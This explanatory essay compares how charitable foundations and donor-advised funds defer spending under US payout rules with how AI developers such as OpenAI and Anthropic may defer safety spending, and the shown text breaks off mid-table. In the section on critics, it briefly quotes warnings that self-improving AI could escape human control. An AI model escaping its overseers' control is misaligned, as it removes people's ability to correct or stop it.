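# Making AI developers spend on safety now: lessons from charitable payout rules and spend-down foundations

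## How an organization can put off its mission while its assets grow

Deferral means putting off spending on a stated mission while the resources meant for it grow. A charitable foundation defers when it invests its endowment, gives away little of it, and argues that a larger endowment will do more good later. A company with a declared public purpose can do the same if it holds that it must first grow big enough to serve that purpose. Donors, legislators and economists have argued about deferral by foundations for about a century. In the 2020s the debate extended to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, above all OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both warn that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and both hold that they need enormous sums of money and computing power to do much about it.

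Critics of the two developers want them to spend more on safety, and sooner. Safety spending here means money, staff or computing power used to find, reduce or guard against harms from AI systems. Both developers already do some safety work, so part of the dispute is whether they are deferring this spending at all.

### The arithmetic of waiting

An organization's payout rate is the share of its assets that it spends on its mission in a year. A fund of 100 that pays out 5 percent at the start of each year and earns 7 percent on the rest ends the first year with 95 × 1.07 = 101.65. The fund and its grants both grow by 1.65 percent a year. If the remaining 95 earned 50 percent instead, as shares in a fast-growing technology company sometimes do, the fund would end the year with 142.5 and grow by 42.5 percent a year despite the same payout rate.

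Over ten years the gap becomes very large:

| Yearly return | Fund after ten years | Total paid out in ten years | Payout rate that would keep the fund level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 118 | 54 | 6.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 3,453 | 394 | 33.3 percent |

With a payout rate *p* and a return *r*, the fund multiplies by (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) each year, so it stays level only when *p* equals *r*/(1 + *r*). The fast-growing fund's yearly grant rises from 5 to 173, but after ten years the fund still holds nearly nine times everything it has given away. A payout floor, meaning a minimum payout rate set by law or contract, can hold an ordinary investment portfolio roughly steady while barely slowing the growth of shares in a booming company.

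Without any payout floor, the result can be worse. Suppose the trustees can spend $100 today or $107 next year, and they believe a dollar will do as much good then as now. By their own test, they should wait. A year later they can spend $107 or wait another year and spend $114.49, so the same test tells them to wait again. If they follow this reasoning every year, the mission never gets any money, which is the worst outcome available. They need some reason to stop waiting. The problem may become more expensive to solve if it is left alone, the money may be lost, or the chance to use it may pass. Formal models of timing are attempts to specify how strong such reasons must be for spending now to be better than waiting.

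### Why a sincere plan to spend later may fail

Suppose the trustees see all this and sincerely resolve to spend the fund five years from now. When the date arrives, the fund is much larger, returns are still high, and every original reason for waiting still applies. Some of the trustees have left, their successors never made the resolution, and the staff would like the fund to last. So the board, also sincerely, moves the date back. This is the commitment problem, in which an organization that honestly plans to spend later may prefer to wait again when the time comes.

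An organization's estimate of how much money its mission requires can also grow. When OpenAI (2024) proposed a new corporate structure, it wrote that in 2019 it had estimated it would need to raise on the order of $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as an autonomous system better than humans at most economically valuable work. By 2024, it wrote, "we once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined". OpenAI also changed its plans for limiting investors' returns. It had capped them, and in 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap as a guard against the company's own incentive to "capture value without bound". By the end of 2024 it planned to issue ordinary shares instead, because investors wanted them at the new scale of funding. OpenAI would answer that it did not make the public wait for AGI, since it says it began to deliver benefits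 with its first product in 2020.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) announced plans for commitments, legible to outsiders, to develop models beyond a certain capability only if the company could meet safety standards. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Neither the profit cap nor the scaling policy was a promise to spend a given sum on safety, but in both cases a company loosened a restraint it had placed on itself and gave reasons that sounded sensible at the time.

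A mortgage, by contrast, requires the borrower to pay a fixed amount on a fixed date. The lender can go to court, and a borrower who defaults can lose the house. An amount, a date, an outside enforcer and a penalty make a commitment binding. Without a date, the debtor can always put off payment until next year, and without an outside enforcer, the debtor can forgive the debt. The amount can be a percentage, but then the parties have to agree on the base it applies to, because five percent of profits is a very different promise from five percent of computing power. When OpenAI finished its restructuring in October 2025, its chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that its nonprofit would initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", but he gave no date.

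### The case for winning first

"Winning" is shorthand for reaching the position that a developer says it needs first, whether that is market leadership, a stock market listing or AGI itself. Developers put it more gently. In *Claude's constitution*, the document that sets out how its models should behave, Anthropic calls commercial success "central to our mission" because it pays for research on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Calvin's list of complaints attributes a blunter comment to Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that one better.

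In a 2023 essay, Anthropic argued that safety research goes badly without close contact with the systems under study. Large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes in sudden and unpredictable ways. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, so a laboratory without such systems may be unable to work on those dangers. Some safety methods also need a capable model, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers against written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. Researchers also have to watch how any method holds up as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone has to produce convincing evidence of it, which Anthropic expects to be possible only with large models. OpenAI made a similar point from experience, writing in 2023 that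 its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

Anthropic also argues that it can raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly, a strategy Amodei calls a "race to the top." In his reply to Calvin, he wrote that the forces behind this are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Anthropic further argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier, because otherwise less careful developers will be.

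Together, these points imply that money spent on staying ahead is indirectly spent on safety, and that a careful company that falls behind has wasted its care. This argument is stronger than an ordinary foundation's case for waiting, because a developer's growth is supposed to produce the knowledge and influence its mission needs, as well as the money. But if keeping up with rivals counts as serving the mission, almost any purchase of chips can be justified as safety spending, and outsiders can't tell whether a developer is investing in its mission or deferring it.

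The developers also propose to do some safety work as they grow. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. The company says it gave safety research priority over public release after it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. But a developer can still put off devoting a larger share of its effort to safety, or giving up more ground to rivals for safety's sake. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, which is a useful test. A developer that keeps postponing that increase is deferring safety, even if its safety team grows every year.

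### Why critics think the money may come too late

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in the summer of 2026 for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. He warns that if the companies succeed in building systems that can improve themselves, progress may go from fast to uncontrollable. He thinks AI agents smarter than any living person may arrive within a couple of years, and that the world needs to prepare far more to be safe with them. On the eve of Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, a coalition criticized the company directly in a statement included in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), saying that Anthropic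 warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) interprets the company's conduct as a plan to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Such a plan defers safety work to a definite point, the pause. CA23 grants that it has several merits, including that commercial success brings real influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 expects that, on current performance, the lead will be less than a month. That estimate is one person's judgement, and Anthropic has not described its strategy in those words. If the estimate is roughly right, no budget, however large, could fit several years of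 research into the pause, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones and new researchers need time to learn.

Anthropic admits in its own essay that the worst cases "might look like optimistic scenarios" until very powerful systems exist, and that signs of trouble may be sudden and hard to spot. A developer that waits for clear evidence before it shifts resources to safety may therefore get it too late to use. The same possibility also supports the win-first argument, since a laboratory that works only with weak models may never see the trouble. Much of the disagreement is about how warning signs will arrive. If today's frontier models show early and milder forms of later dangers, a developer at the frontier can raise its safety spending as it learns, but if the dangers arrive abruptly, it has to spend the money beforehand.

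### Three pools of money

"AI safety money" can refer to three different pools, and a promise about one of them does not bind the others.

A developer's own budget pays for its staff and computing power, and is the most direct way to fund work on models the company has not released. Product teams cannot use the money or chips that go to safety. Safety spending is hard to separate from product spending, though, because much of the work serves both purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made chatbots far more useful and therefore more valuable. Anthropic says that people in the field often debate whether it "really" was safety research, but maintains that it was.

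A nonprofit that holds shares in a developer has a separate pool of assets that grows with the company. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, controls OpenAI's business and holds a stake that Taylor valued at about $130 billion in October 2025. He wrote that the restructuring gave it a path to major resources "before AGI arrives", so the stated plan is not to wait until the race ends. When OpenAI set up a commission to advise on the nonprofit's work, it asked readers to imagine a philanthropy whose capacity grows with the value of its affiliated company. The foundation resembles the fund that earns 50 percent, but its payout is far smaller. By the end of 2025 its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

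Founders and staff own the remaining pool personally. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and about half of its employees take part in a scheme that matches the shares they pledge, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Most such wealth is hard to spend until the shares trade, so it depends closely on the company's success. Its value is also unstable. Nolan reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day on the stock market, but closer to $1 trillion before the end of the month.

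Anthropic's new fund does not fit neatly into any of the three. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval, and lets the board add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. One such step would more than double the fund's value, from 5 percent of a company worth 100 to 7 percent of one worth 150. But the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and the uses announced as examples are large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whom AI displaces. Safety research stays in the ordinary budget because, Anthropic says, it also has commercial value. Anthropic says roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to the "public good", counting the founders' and employees' pledges, but readers cannot work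 out from that figure how much the company will spend on safety, or when.

### The legal forms

Both OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Delaware created the form in 2013, according to Fortune (2025), and a company must define its public purpose when it incorporates. Anthropic's 2021 certificate, quoted by Willison (2026), commits it to develop advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison points out that such a company is not a nonprofit and so need not file the yearly public documents that US charities send to the tax authority. The form also does not require directors to spend any set share of revenue or assets on the public purpose.

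American charities fall into two main tax classes. A public charity has no general minimum payout, so its board may let its assets grow for as long as it chooses. A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one donor or family, must spend about 5 percent of its investment assets each year.

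## The five percent payout rule for American private foundations

Before 1969, no federal law set how much of its money an American foundation had to give away. A donor could take a tax deduction immediately, and the foundation could invest the money tax-free while charities waited for it. Congress responded in 1969 by setting a minimum payout, and there is now more than half a century of evidence on how it has worked.

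### How Congress arrived at a floor

Lawmakers had been concerned for some time about the delay between a gift to a foundation and the foundation's grants. In 1964 they let donors deduct gifts to public charities up to 30 percent of income but kept the limit for gifts to private foundations at 20 percent. Clotfelter (1985), in *Foundations*, gives that delay as the official reason for the lower limit.

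Wright Patman, a populist Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted to go much further. From 1961 he combed through foundations' tax returns and financial statements, and he eventually produced more than five thousand pages of reports, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. He argued that the very rich were using foundations to escape tax, leaving ordinary families to make up the difference. Fishman (2020), in *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty*, writes that some of Patman's data was inaccurate and that he gave little sense of how common the misdeeds were. But he helped push the Treasury to carry out a proper study.

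The Treasury examined 1,300 foundations, including every one with assets of $10 million or more. In its 1965 report, it cleared most of them of wrongdoing but found that some had accumulated wealth while giving very little to charity. Survey figures that Clotfelter reproduces show that in 1962 about 9 percent of foundations gave away 1 percent or less of their net worth, another 10 percent gave between 1 and 3 percent, and nearly half gave more than 10 percent. Among foundations with over $10 million, however, 54 percent gave less than 6 percent. These rates use the book value of assets, so foundations whose shares had risen in price gave an even smaller percentage of market value. Clotfelter adds that nobody could tell how much of the low giving was deliberate accumulation and how much came from owning company stock that paid small dividends.

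The Treasury proposed that foundations spend all their income each year, and that grantmaking foundations spend at least a fixed percentage of their investment assets even if their income was lower. Congress did not act on the proposal for four years. The tax hearings of 1969 then went badly for foundations. The president of the Ford Foundation had to defend $131,000 in travel and study grants to eight former aides of the assassinated senator Robert Kennedy. John D. Rockefeller III said that his giving had freed him from income tax since 1961, though he had voluntarily paid 5 to 10 percent.

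Rockefeller and others recruited a businessman, Peter Peterson, to lead a private commission to defend the foundations. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Foundation Tax Became the Minimum-Payout Rule* (2008), Peterson recalls persuading Russell Long, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, to drop a heavy tax on foundations in favor of "this minimum-payout idea I had". He may well have persuaded Long, but the Treasury had proposed a minimum payout in 1965, and the House bill of August 1969 already contained one.

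The Senate committee also wanted to end each foundation's tax exemption after forty years. The full Senate rejected that limit, and President Nixon signed the Tax Reform Act on December 30, 1969. The act required a foundation to pay out its net investment income or a fixed percentage of its assets, originally 6 percent, whichever was greater. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*, a defense of the current rate by an association of donors, explains that lawmakers expected foundations to earn 8 percent a year and lose 2 percent to inflation. They chose a rate they thought a foundation could pay forever.

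Inflation and poor markets in the 1970s upset that calculation, and in 1976 Congress lowered the fixed percentage to 5. The income test, which remained until 1981, counted interest and dividends but not long-term capital gains. A foundation whose bonds yielded 10 percent therefore had to give away the whole 10 percent, even if inflation was eroding its principal, while one with fast-rising shares and small dividends owed only the fixed percentage. Since 1981 the minimum has been a flat 5 percent of assets.

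### What section 4942 requires

Under the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4942* (2015), the base is the market value of all the foundation's assets except those it uses directly for its charitable purpose, such as a museum building, minus any debt it took on to buy the included assets. Foundations must value publicly traded securities every month, which keeps them from choosing a convenient date. A foundation may claim a discount of up to 10 percent on shares in a closely held company or on a block of shares too large to sell quickly at the market price. It can also leave out 1.5 percent of its assets as cash on hand for charitable work, according to The NonProfit Times' *A Half-Century of the 5% Rule* (2022). The foundation then takes 5 percent of what remains and subtracts the federal taxes it owes on its investment income.

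Qualifying spending, meaning spending that counts toward the minimum, is broader than grants. It includes:

- reasonable and necessary administrative costs, such as salaries, audits and legal fees;
- buildings and equipment for direct charitable use;
- program-related investments, which are loans or share purchases made mainly for a charitable purpose.

If a borrower repays a charitable loan, the foundation must add the repayment to the amount it must pay out that year, so it can't meet the requirement by lending the same money repeatedly. A gift to an organization that the foundation or its insiders control generally doesn't count unless the recipient spends it by the end of the following year. Grants to donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants later, do count.

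A foundation has until the end of the following year to pay each year's minimum. Congress also allowed for uneven spending. If a foundation persuades the Treasury that setting money aside would serve a project better than paying at once, it can count the money immediately and pay it within five years. If it pays more than the minimum, it can use the excess to reduce its obligation over the next five years.

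A foundation that misses the deadline owes a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall. If it hasn't made up the shortfall within ninety days of a notice from the tax authority, it owes a further 100 percent, so the penalties exceed the shortfall itself. Congress doubled most of the first-stage penalties on foundations in 2006, according to the Council on Foundations' *Private Foundation Excise Tax Rates*, and the 30 percent rate was still in force in February 2026.

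### One foundation's year

Suppose a foundation has average investment assets of $10 million in 2026 and earns $1 million in investment income, which Congress taxes at 1.39 percent.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average market value of investment assets | $10,000,000 |
| Less 1.5 percent cash allowance | −$150,000 |
| Base | $9,850,000 |
| 5 percent of the base | $492,500 |
| Less tax on investment income | −$13,900 |
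| Required spending for 2026 | $478,600 |

(Philanthropy Roundtable works the same example and gets $506,400, because it adds the tax where the statute subtracts it.)

During 2026 the foundation makes $300,000 in grants, spends $60,000 running its grant program and lends $50,000 to a charitable clinic at low interest. If it owed nothing from 2025, all $410,000 counts toward its 2026 minimum, which leaves $68,600 to pay by the end of 2027. The foundation can therefore obey the law while making grants worth 3 percent of its assets in 2026. If it pays nothing in 2027, it owes a tax of $20,580 at the start of 2028, and it risks another $68,600 if it ignores the notice. If it had spent $600,000 in 2026, it could have used the extra $121,400 against later years' minimums.

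The grace period matters most when assets are growing fast. If a foundation's average assets rise by half from one year to the next, and it pays each year's 5 percent as late as permitted, it pays out only 3.3 percent of its current assets.

### How much foundations pay out

Most foundations stay close to the minimum. Flannery (2023), in *The 5 Percent Foundation Payout Requirement May Be a Floor*, calculated payout rates from electronic tax returns, counting everything that the tax authority counts. Flannery works for the Institute for Policy Studies, which campaigns for a higher floor, while Philanthropy Roundtable argues against one. But the medians they report are very similar:

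| Foundations | Years | Median payout rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12,000 foundations | 2006–2010 | 5.1 percent | Philanthropy Roundtable |
| More than 100,000 tax returns | 2018 | 5.5 percent | Philanthropy Roundtable |
| Grantmaking foundations that filed electronically | 2015–2021 | 5.2 to 5.6 percent, by year | Flannery |
| Those with $1 billion or more | 2015–2021 | 4.6 to 5.4 percent, by year | Flannery |

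Defenders of the current rule prefer to cite the average payout, which is usually above 7 percent. It is higher partly because some foundations keep no real endowment and soon pass on the money that a family or company gives them. A study of nearly 50,000 filings for the Council of Michigan Foundations found a median payout of 60 percent or more among foundations without endowments. The median was 5.3 to 5.7 percent among those with endowments, which are the relevant group for deferral.

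The largest foundations pay out the smallest share of their assets. *Many Large Private Foundations Fail to Pay Out 5% of Assets* reports on an analysis of the 40 largest by John Seitz, whose firm FoundationMark tracks foundations' investments. He found five years of data for 36 of them, and 17 of those had averaged less than 5 percent. They may still have complied with the law, since the deductions, the carryover and the grace period can all bring the measured rate below 5 percent. The same article reports that Elon Musk's foundation faced a possible 30 percent tax on whatever remained of a shortfall from 2022.

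Some foundations choose to pay out more than 5 percent. The MacArthur Foundation raised its target to 6 percent in 2025 and later reported an actual rate of 7.1 percent. In *Philanthropy's best-kept secret*, Arcot (2026) says this made news because so few large foundations had done anything like it. She also cites a survey in which a meaningful share of foundations set their payout by calculating the 5 percent minimum and paying no more.

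### Has the floor become a ceiling?

Foundations' payout rates could cluster just above 5 percent for two reasons. The law may have raised payouts at foundations that would otherwise have paid 2 or 3 percent, or it may have lowered them at foundations that would have paid 7 percent by making 5 percent seem respectable. The evidence for the first explanation is much stronger.

Data from soon after the 1969 Act is poor. In one study that Clotfelter cites, the average payout of 326 large foundations rose from 4.2 percent in 1968 to 6.6 percent in 1973. But share prices fell over the same period, which raises the payout rate even if grants stay the same. Clotfelter judged that the Act had probably raised payouts slightly. By 1979 the smallest foundations were distributing more than three times what the law required, while those with $10 million or more exceeded their minimum by only 11 percent.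 So the floor mainly constrained large foundations, which receive few new gifts.

The 1981 change is a better test because it lowered the requirement for many foundations at once. Meckstroth's *Private Foundations as Investors and Distributors of Tax-Exempt Charitable Dollars 1974-87*, an analysis by the federal tax authority, found that 35 percent of foundations in 1982 and 32 percent in 1983 paid less than the old rule would have required. The median payout rate fell from 9.7 percent in 1982 to 6.9 percent in 1986. Rising asset values must explain part of that fall, but they can't explain why a third of foundations went below the old minimum as soon as the law allowed it. Many had evidently been paying that much only because the old rule required it.

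Evidence that the floor leads generous foundations to give less is weaker. The survey Arcot cites suggests such a ceiling effect, but proving it would require knowing what those foundations would have given without an official number to aim at. The 1962 figures offer little support for the effect, since most large foundations were then paying out less than 6 percent with no floor in place.

For years Congress also tried to encourage giving by halving the 2 percent tax on investment income for foundations whose payout passed a benchmark. Sansing and Yetman (2006), in *Governing private foundations using the tax law*, are credited with noticing that the sudden drop in the rate created a "cliff effect", in which a foundation just short of the benchmark could save more in tax than it would spend on the extra giving. Foundations still missed these savings. A later survey, *The Failure of Private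 Foundations to Anticipate Distribution Shortfalls*, describes one that could have saved $15,613 in tax by distributing another $318. Even a generous incentive has little effect if foundations don't check their payout before the year ends.

### What happened to the assets

Foundations as a group have grown under the rule. In constant 1972 dollars, their assets rose from $23.0 billion in 1962 to $27.4 billion in 1979, despite the bad markets of the 1970s. After the 1981 change, assets grew faster than giving, rising 56 percent after inflation from 1982 to 1987 while distributions rose 38 percent.

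*Investing with Purpose* (Binfarè and Zimmerschied, 2023) used tax data covering most foundation wealth from 1991 to 2016. Over that period, before adjusting for inflation, total assets grew from about $150 billion to nearly $800 billion, and yearly distributions grew from about $10 billion to more than $50 billion. Some of this growth came from new foundations and new gifts, so it doesn't show that a typical foundation grew fivefold. But investments also returned an average of 9.2 percent a year, weighted by size, which was enough to cover a 5 percent payout and inflation. *A Bipartisan Plan to Raise the Foundation Payout Rate* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025) put the assets of US philanthropies at nearly $1.7 trillion as of October 2025 and proposed raising the payout floor by one or two percentage points.

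The rule also seems to have changed how foundations invest. When interest rates fall, a cautious portfolio no longer earns enough to cover the 5 percent payout, so a foundation must either shrink or take more risk. Binfarè and Zimmerschied found that foundations increased the share of their portfolios in stocks by 0.73 percentage points for each one-point fall in the yield on ten-year government bonds. Foundations that had been paying out close to the minimum shifted most toward stocks, which suggests that the rule was part of the cause. Government debt fell from 22 percent of foundations' portfolios in 1991 to 2 percent in 2016.

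### The dispute over the right rate

Advocates of a higher floor point out that the donor's tax deduction reduces public revenue at the time of the gift, even if the foundation doesn't spend the money for a century. Galle (2016), in *Pay It Forward?*, adds that when foundations wait, society loses the chance to learn from what early grants achieve, and money moves from a time when it is scarce to a time when foundations will have plenty. He grants that saving for a crisis can make sense, but says the foundation should then be free to spend heavily when the crisis comes. In *The Quick Spending and the Dead* (2021), he argues that long-lived foundations tend to waste money.

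He has also accused foundation managers of liking big endowments because they bring status and job security. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What's So Special About 5*, the chief financial officer of the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation called the accusation "just nuts" and pointed out that investment staff could earn far more at a brokerage. The pay comparison is a better reply to the charge about job security than to the one about status.

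Other reformers would keep the 5 percent rate but narrow what counts toward it. Philanthropy Roundtable calculated that administrative and other operating expenses averaged 13.9 percent of spending at the fifteen largest foundations in 2021. At that ratio, a foundation that pays out 5 percent of its assets gives only about 4.3 percent in grants. In 2003 two members of Congress introduced a bill to stop foundations from counting administrative costs, but it failed.

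Defenders reply that a higher rate would give charities more now and much less later. In a 1977 analysis summarized by Clotfelter, the economist C. Eugene Steuerle wrote that a foundation's real assets grow as long as its payout rate is lower than its real return plus the rate at which new gifts arrive. An old endowment that gets no new gifts therefore grows only if its real return exceeds its payout rate. A study of 33 Michigan foundations found an average real return of 5.27 percent a year from 1973 to 1997. A foundation that earned that return every year and made its payout at the start of the year could spend almost exactly 5.0 percent without shrinking. Because returns vary, the study put the chance of keeping up with inflation over 25 years at 58 percent with a 5 percent payout and 43 percent with a 6 percent payout.

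Galle disputes such estimates. Using more than 200,000 yearly records, he found that private foundations earned about twice as much as earlier studies funded by the industry's lobbyists had reported, and he concluded that the law could require a much higher payout. Binfarè and Zimmerschied's simulations are less reassuring. With a constant 5 percent payout, a portfolio of 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds lost real value over a century in 64 percent of runs. A portfolio with a large share of hedge funds, private equity and similar assets lost real value in only 25 percent, but Binfarè and Zimmerschied used returns from 1996 to 2016, which they regard as better than investors should now expect.

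Philanthropy Roundtable assumes a real return of only 1.7 percent in its simulation. A foundation that starts with $1 million and pays out 5 percent a year grants $50,000 in the first year and about $21,000, after inflation, in the thirtieth. If it pays out 10 percent, as the Institute for Policy Studies recommends, its grants in the thirtieth year fall below $9,000. Philanthropy Roundtable calls this a significant reduction in long-term giving.

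But the comparison leaves out the first 29 years. Even on the gloomy assumption of a steady 1.7 percent real return, the foundation paying 10 percent makes larger grants than the one paying 5 percent for the first thirteen years. Over thirty years it gives away about $1.10 million in today's money, compared with $0.95 million, and it ends with about $70,000, compared with $356,000. Whether giving more over those three decades is worth leaving less for later depends on how urgent the problem is. Binfarè and Zimmerschied, who favor a more flexible rule, say that foundations fighting hunger have reason to spend faster than those supporting the arts.

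Showing that a given rate erodes endowments does not settle the debate over the payout rate, because erosion is a failure only if the foundation ought to last forever. Congress rejected a forty-year limit on foundations' lifespans in 1969, but it never required any foundation to be permanent.

A higher floor may also lead donors to choose other kinds of organization. Gary (2024) notes that a donor can avoid the payout rule by using a social welfare organization, another tax-exempt form, but loses the income tax deduction. Almost 5,000 grantmaking foundations, about 15 percent of the total, closed in the few years after the 1969 Act, and fewer new ones opened. It is unclear how much the payout rule contributed, because the fall in new foundations had started before the Act, and the Act imposed many other restrictions at the same time.

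### Rates in other countries

Canada's minimum payout rate was 5 percent of assets in the 1970s, 4.5 percent in the 1980s and 3.5 percent from 2004, when the government wanted to bring it into line with long-run returns. In 2023 the government raised the rate back to 5 percent for assets above one million Canadian dollars, to increase grants after the pandemic. Australia's 2009 guidelines for private ancillary funds, its nearest equivalent to family foundations, also set a minimum of 5 percent of net assets.

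Several European countries base the required payout on income instead of assets. German foundations must spend about two thirds of their net income from interest and dividends. Philanthropy Roundtable applied that rule to the Ford Foundation's accounts for 2019 to 2021 and got a required payout of 0.4 to 0.7 percent of assets, while Ford actually paid out 5 to 6.6 percent.

Some American states discourage high payouts, unlike the federal rule, which sets a minimum. Since 2006, about a dozen have passed laws that presume a charity's managers are acting imprudently if they spend more than about 7 percent of its assets in a year. Managers can rebut the presumption, but Galle found that foundation spending slowed significantly in those states.

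### The limit on owning a business

The 1969 Act included a separate rule on what foundations may own. Families had been giving company shares to their foundations, taking the tax deduction and keeping control of the business. Such a foundation has little reason to press the company for dividends or sell its shares, so charities may receive almost nothing. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Senator Long and other members of Congress complained about hundreds of company-created foundations that did little more than pass on dividends of 1 or 2 percent a year.

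Under the excess business holdings rule, a foundation and its insiders, including major donors and their families, generally can't own more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock between them. The Act gave existing foundations long transition periods. A foundation that receives too large a stake as a gift generally has five years to dispose of the excess. The Ford Foundation held 83 percent of Ford Motor's stock in 1955, according to Binfarè and Zimmerschied. It started selling well before the Act and sold its last shares in 1974.

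The limit on business holdings forces a foundation to sell shares but not to spend the proceeds. Suppose a foundation owns 60 percent of a company worth $10 billion, all in voting stock, and the foundation's insiders own none. It must sell shares worth $4 billion, but it can put all of it into an index fund. The sale leaves its investment assets at $6 billion and its required payout at about $300 million a year. Only the payout floor requires money to leave the foundation. If the company pays no dividend, the foundation may have to sell shares every year to raise cash for the payout.

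The rule also does not limit how much of a foundation's wealth can depend on one company. A stake of well under 20 percent in a very large corporation can make up most of a foundation's endowment, and more than a tenth of the largest foundations hold over 30 percent of their investments in a single stock. Among the large foundations that Binfarè and Zimmerschied examined, such stocks returned about 18 percent a year on average, compared with 11 percent for the market, but their returns were more than twice as volatile as the market's.

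## Donor-advised funds and university endowments: large charitable pools without a payout floor

Donor-advised funds and university endowments get tax advantages similar to those of private foundations but, like the OpenAI Foundation, have no payout floor. Critics accuse donors and universities of hoarding. The evidence is mixed, and for donor-advised funds it depends heavily on how one measures payout.

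### How a donor-advised fund works

A donor gives cash or shares to a sponsor, which is a public charity such as a community foundation or the charitable arm of an investment company. The sponsor puts the gift in an account and invests it tax-free. The donor can recommend grants to working charities at any time. National Philanthropic Trust, itself a large sponsor, notes that these recommendations are not binding and that the sponsor has exclusive legal control of the money, though in practice sponsors rarely refuse.

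The donor takes the whole tax deduction in the year of the gift. If the deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, a gift of $1 million saves the donor $350,000 in tax. The law sets no deadline for any of that million to reach a working charity.

Donor-advised funds held nearly $328 billion in total assets, according to Greenberg (2026) in *Charitable giving starts with values, not tax breaks, advisors say*. *The Annual DAF Report 2025*, which TaxProf Blog quotes, says donors put $89.6 billion into 3.56 million accounts in 2024, while sponsors granted $64.9 billion. Assets grew by 27.5 percent that year to $326.5 billion. Gifts exceeded grants by about $25 billion, so roughly $46 billion of the growth must have come from investments.

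The report puts the 2024 payout rate at 25.3 percent, about five times the floor for private foundations. The usual formula divides the year's grants by sponsors' assets at the end of the previous year. But donors often give money and recommend grants from it within the same year, so the formula counts those grants but not the gifts that paid for them. Dividing the 2024 grants by all the money available for granting, which is the grants plus the assets left at the end of the year, gives 16.6 percent. In *Calculating DAF Payout and What We Learn When We Do It Correctly*, the economist James Andreoni and the law professor Ray Madoff argue that the industry's preferred method overstates payout by more than half. They add that some grants are only transfers from one sponsor to another. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donor Advised Funds* puts these transfers at billions of dollars a year.

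Even the corrected rate is well above what most endowed foundations pay. Donor-advised funds as a group pass on money fairly quickly, but the average can hide many idle accounts.

### How an average hides idle accounts

Suppose a sponsor has ten accounts of $100,000 each:

| Accounts | Grants from each this year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 1 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
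| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 |
| **All 10** | | **$200,000** |

The sponsor's payout rate is 20 percent, but the median account paid nothing. If the six idle accounts earn 7 percent a year and stay idle, they will nearly double in a decade. A 5 percent floor on the sponsor would not affect them, because the active donors' grants already bring the sponsor's overall rate to four times that level.

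The DAF Research Collaborative, a group of academic researchers, points out that sponsors' public tax filings report totals, not individual accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of Charitable Giving and Donor Advised Funds* (2012) therefore examined sponsors that had only one account in 2008, since their totals show what a single account paid out. Their average payout rate was over 10 percent, but 53 percent made no grants and more than 70 percent paid out less than 5 percent. Among sponsors with at least 100 accounts, fewer than 4 percent paid out less than 5 percent. Sponsors with a single account are unusual, so these figures may not describe accounts in general, but they support the conclusion that a floor would have to apply to each account to have much effect.

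Later researchers obtained records of individual accounts. A study by the Council of Michigan Foundations, described in *New Research Suggests DAF Payout Is Worse Than We Thought*, found a median payout of 3.1 percent for donor-advised funds in 2018, compared with 5.9 percent for the state's private foundations. *The National Study on Donor Advised Funds* (Heist, Vance-McMullen and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger sample of more than 50,000 accounts from 111 programs that volunteered anonymized data. Another study, covered in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Biggest Donor Advised Funds Are Slower to Distribute Assets, Study Finds*, followed accounts for four years.

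| Study | Period | Median payout rate | Accounts that paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Michigan Foundations | Single years | 3.1 percent (2018) | 35 percent (2020) |
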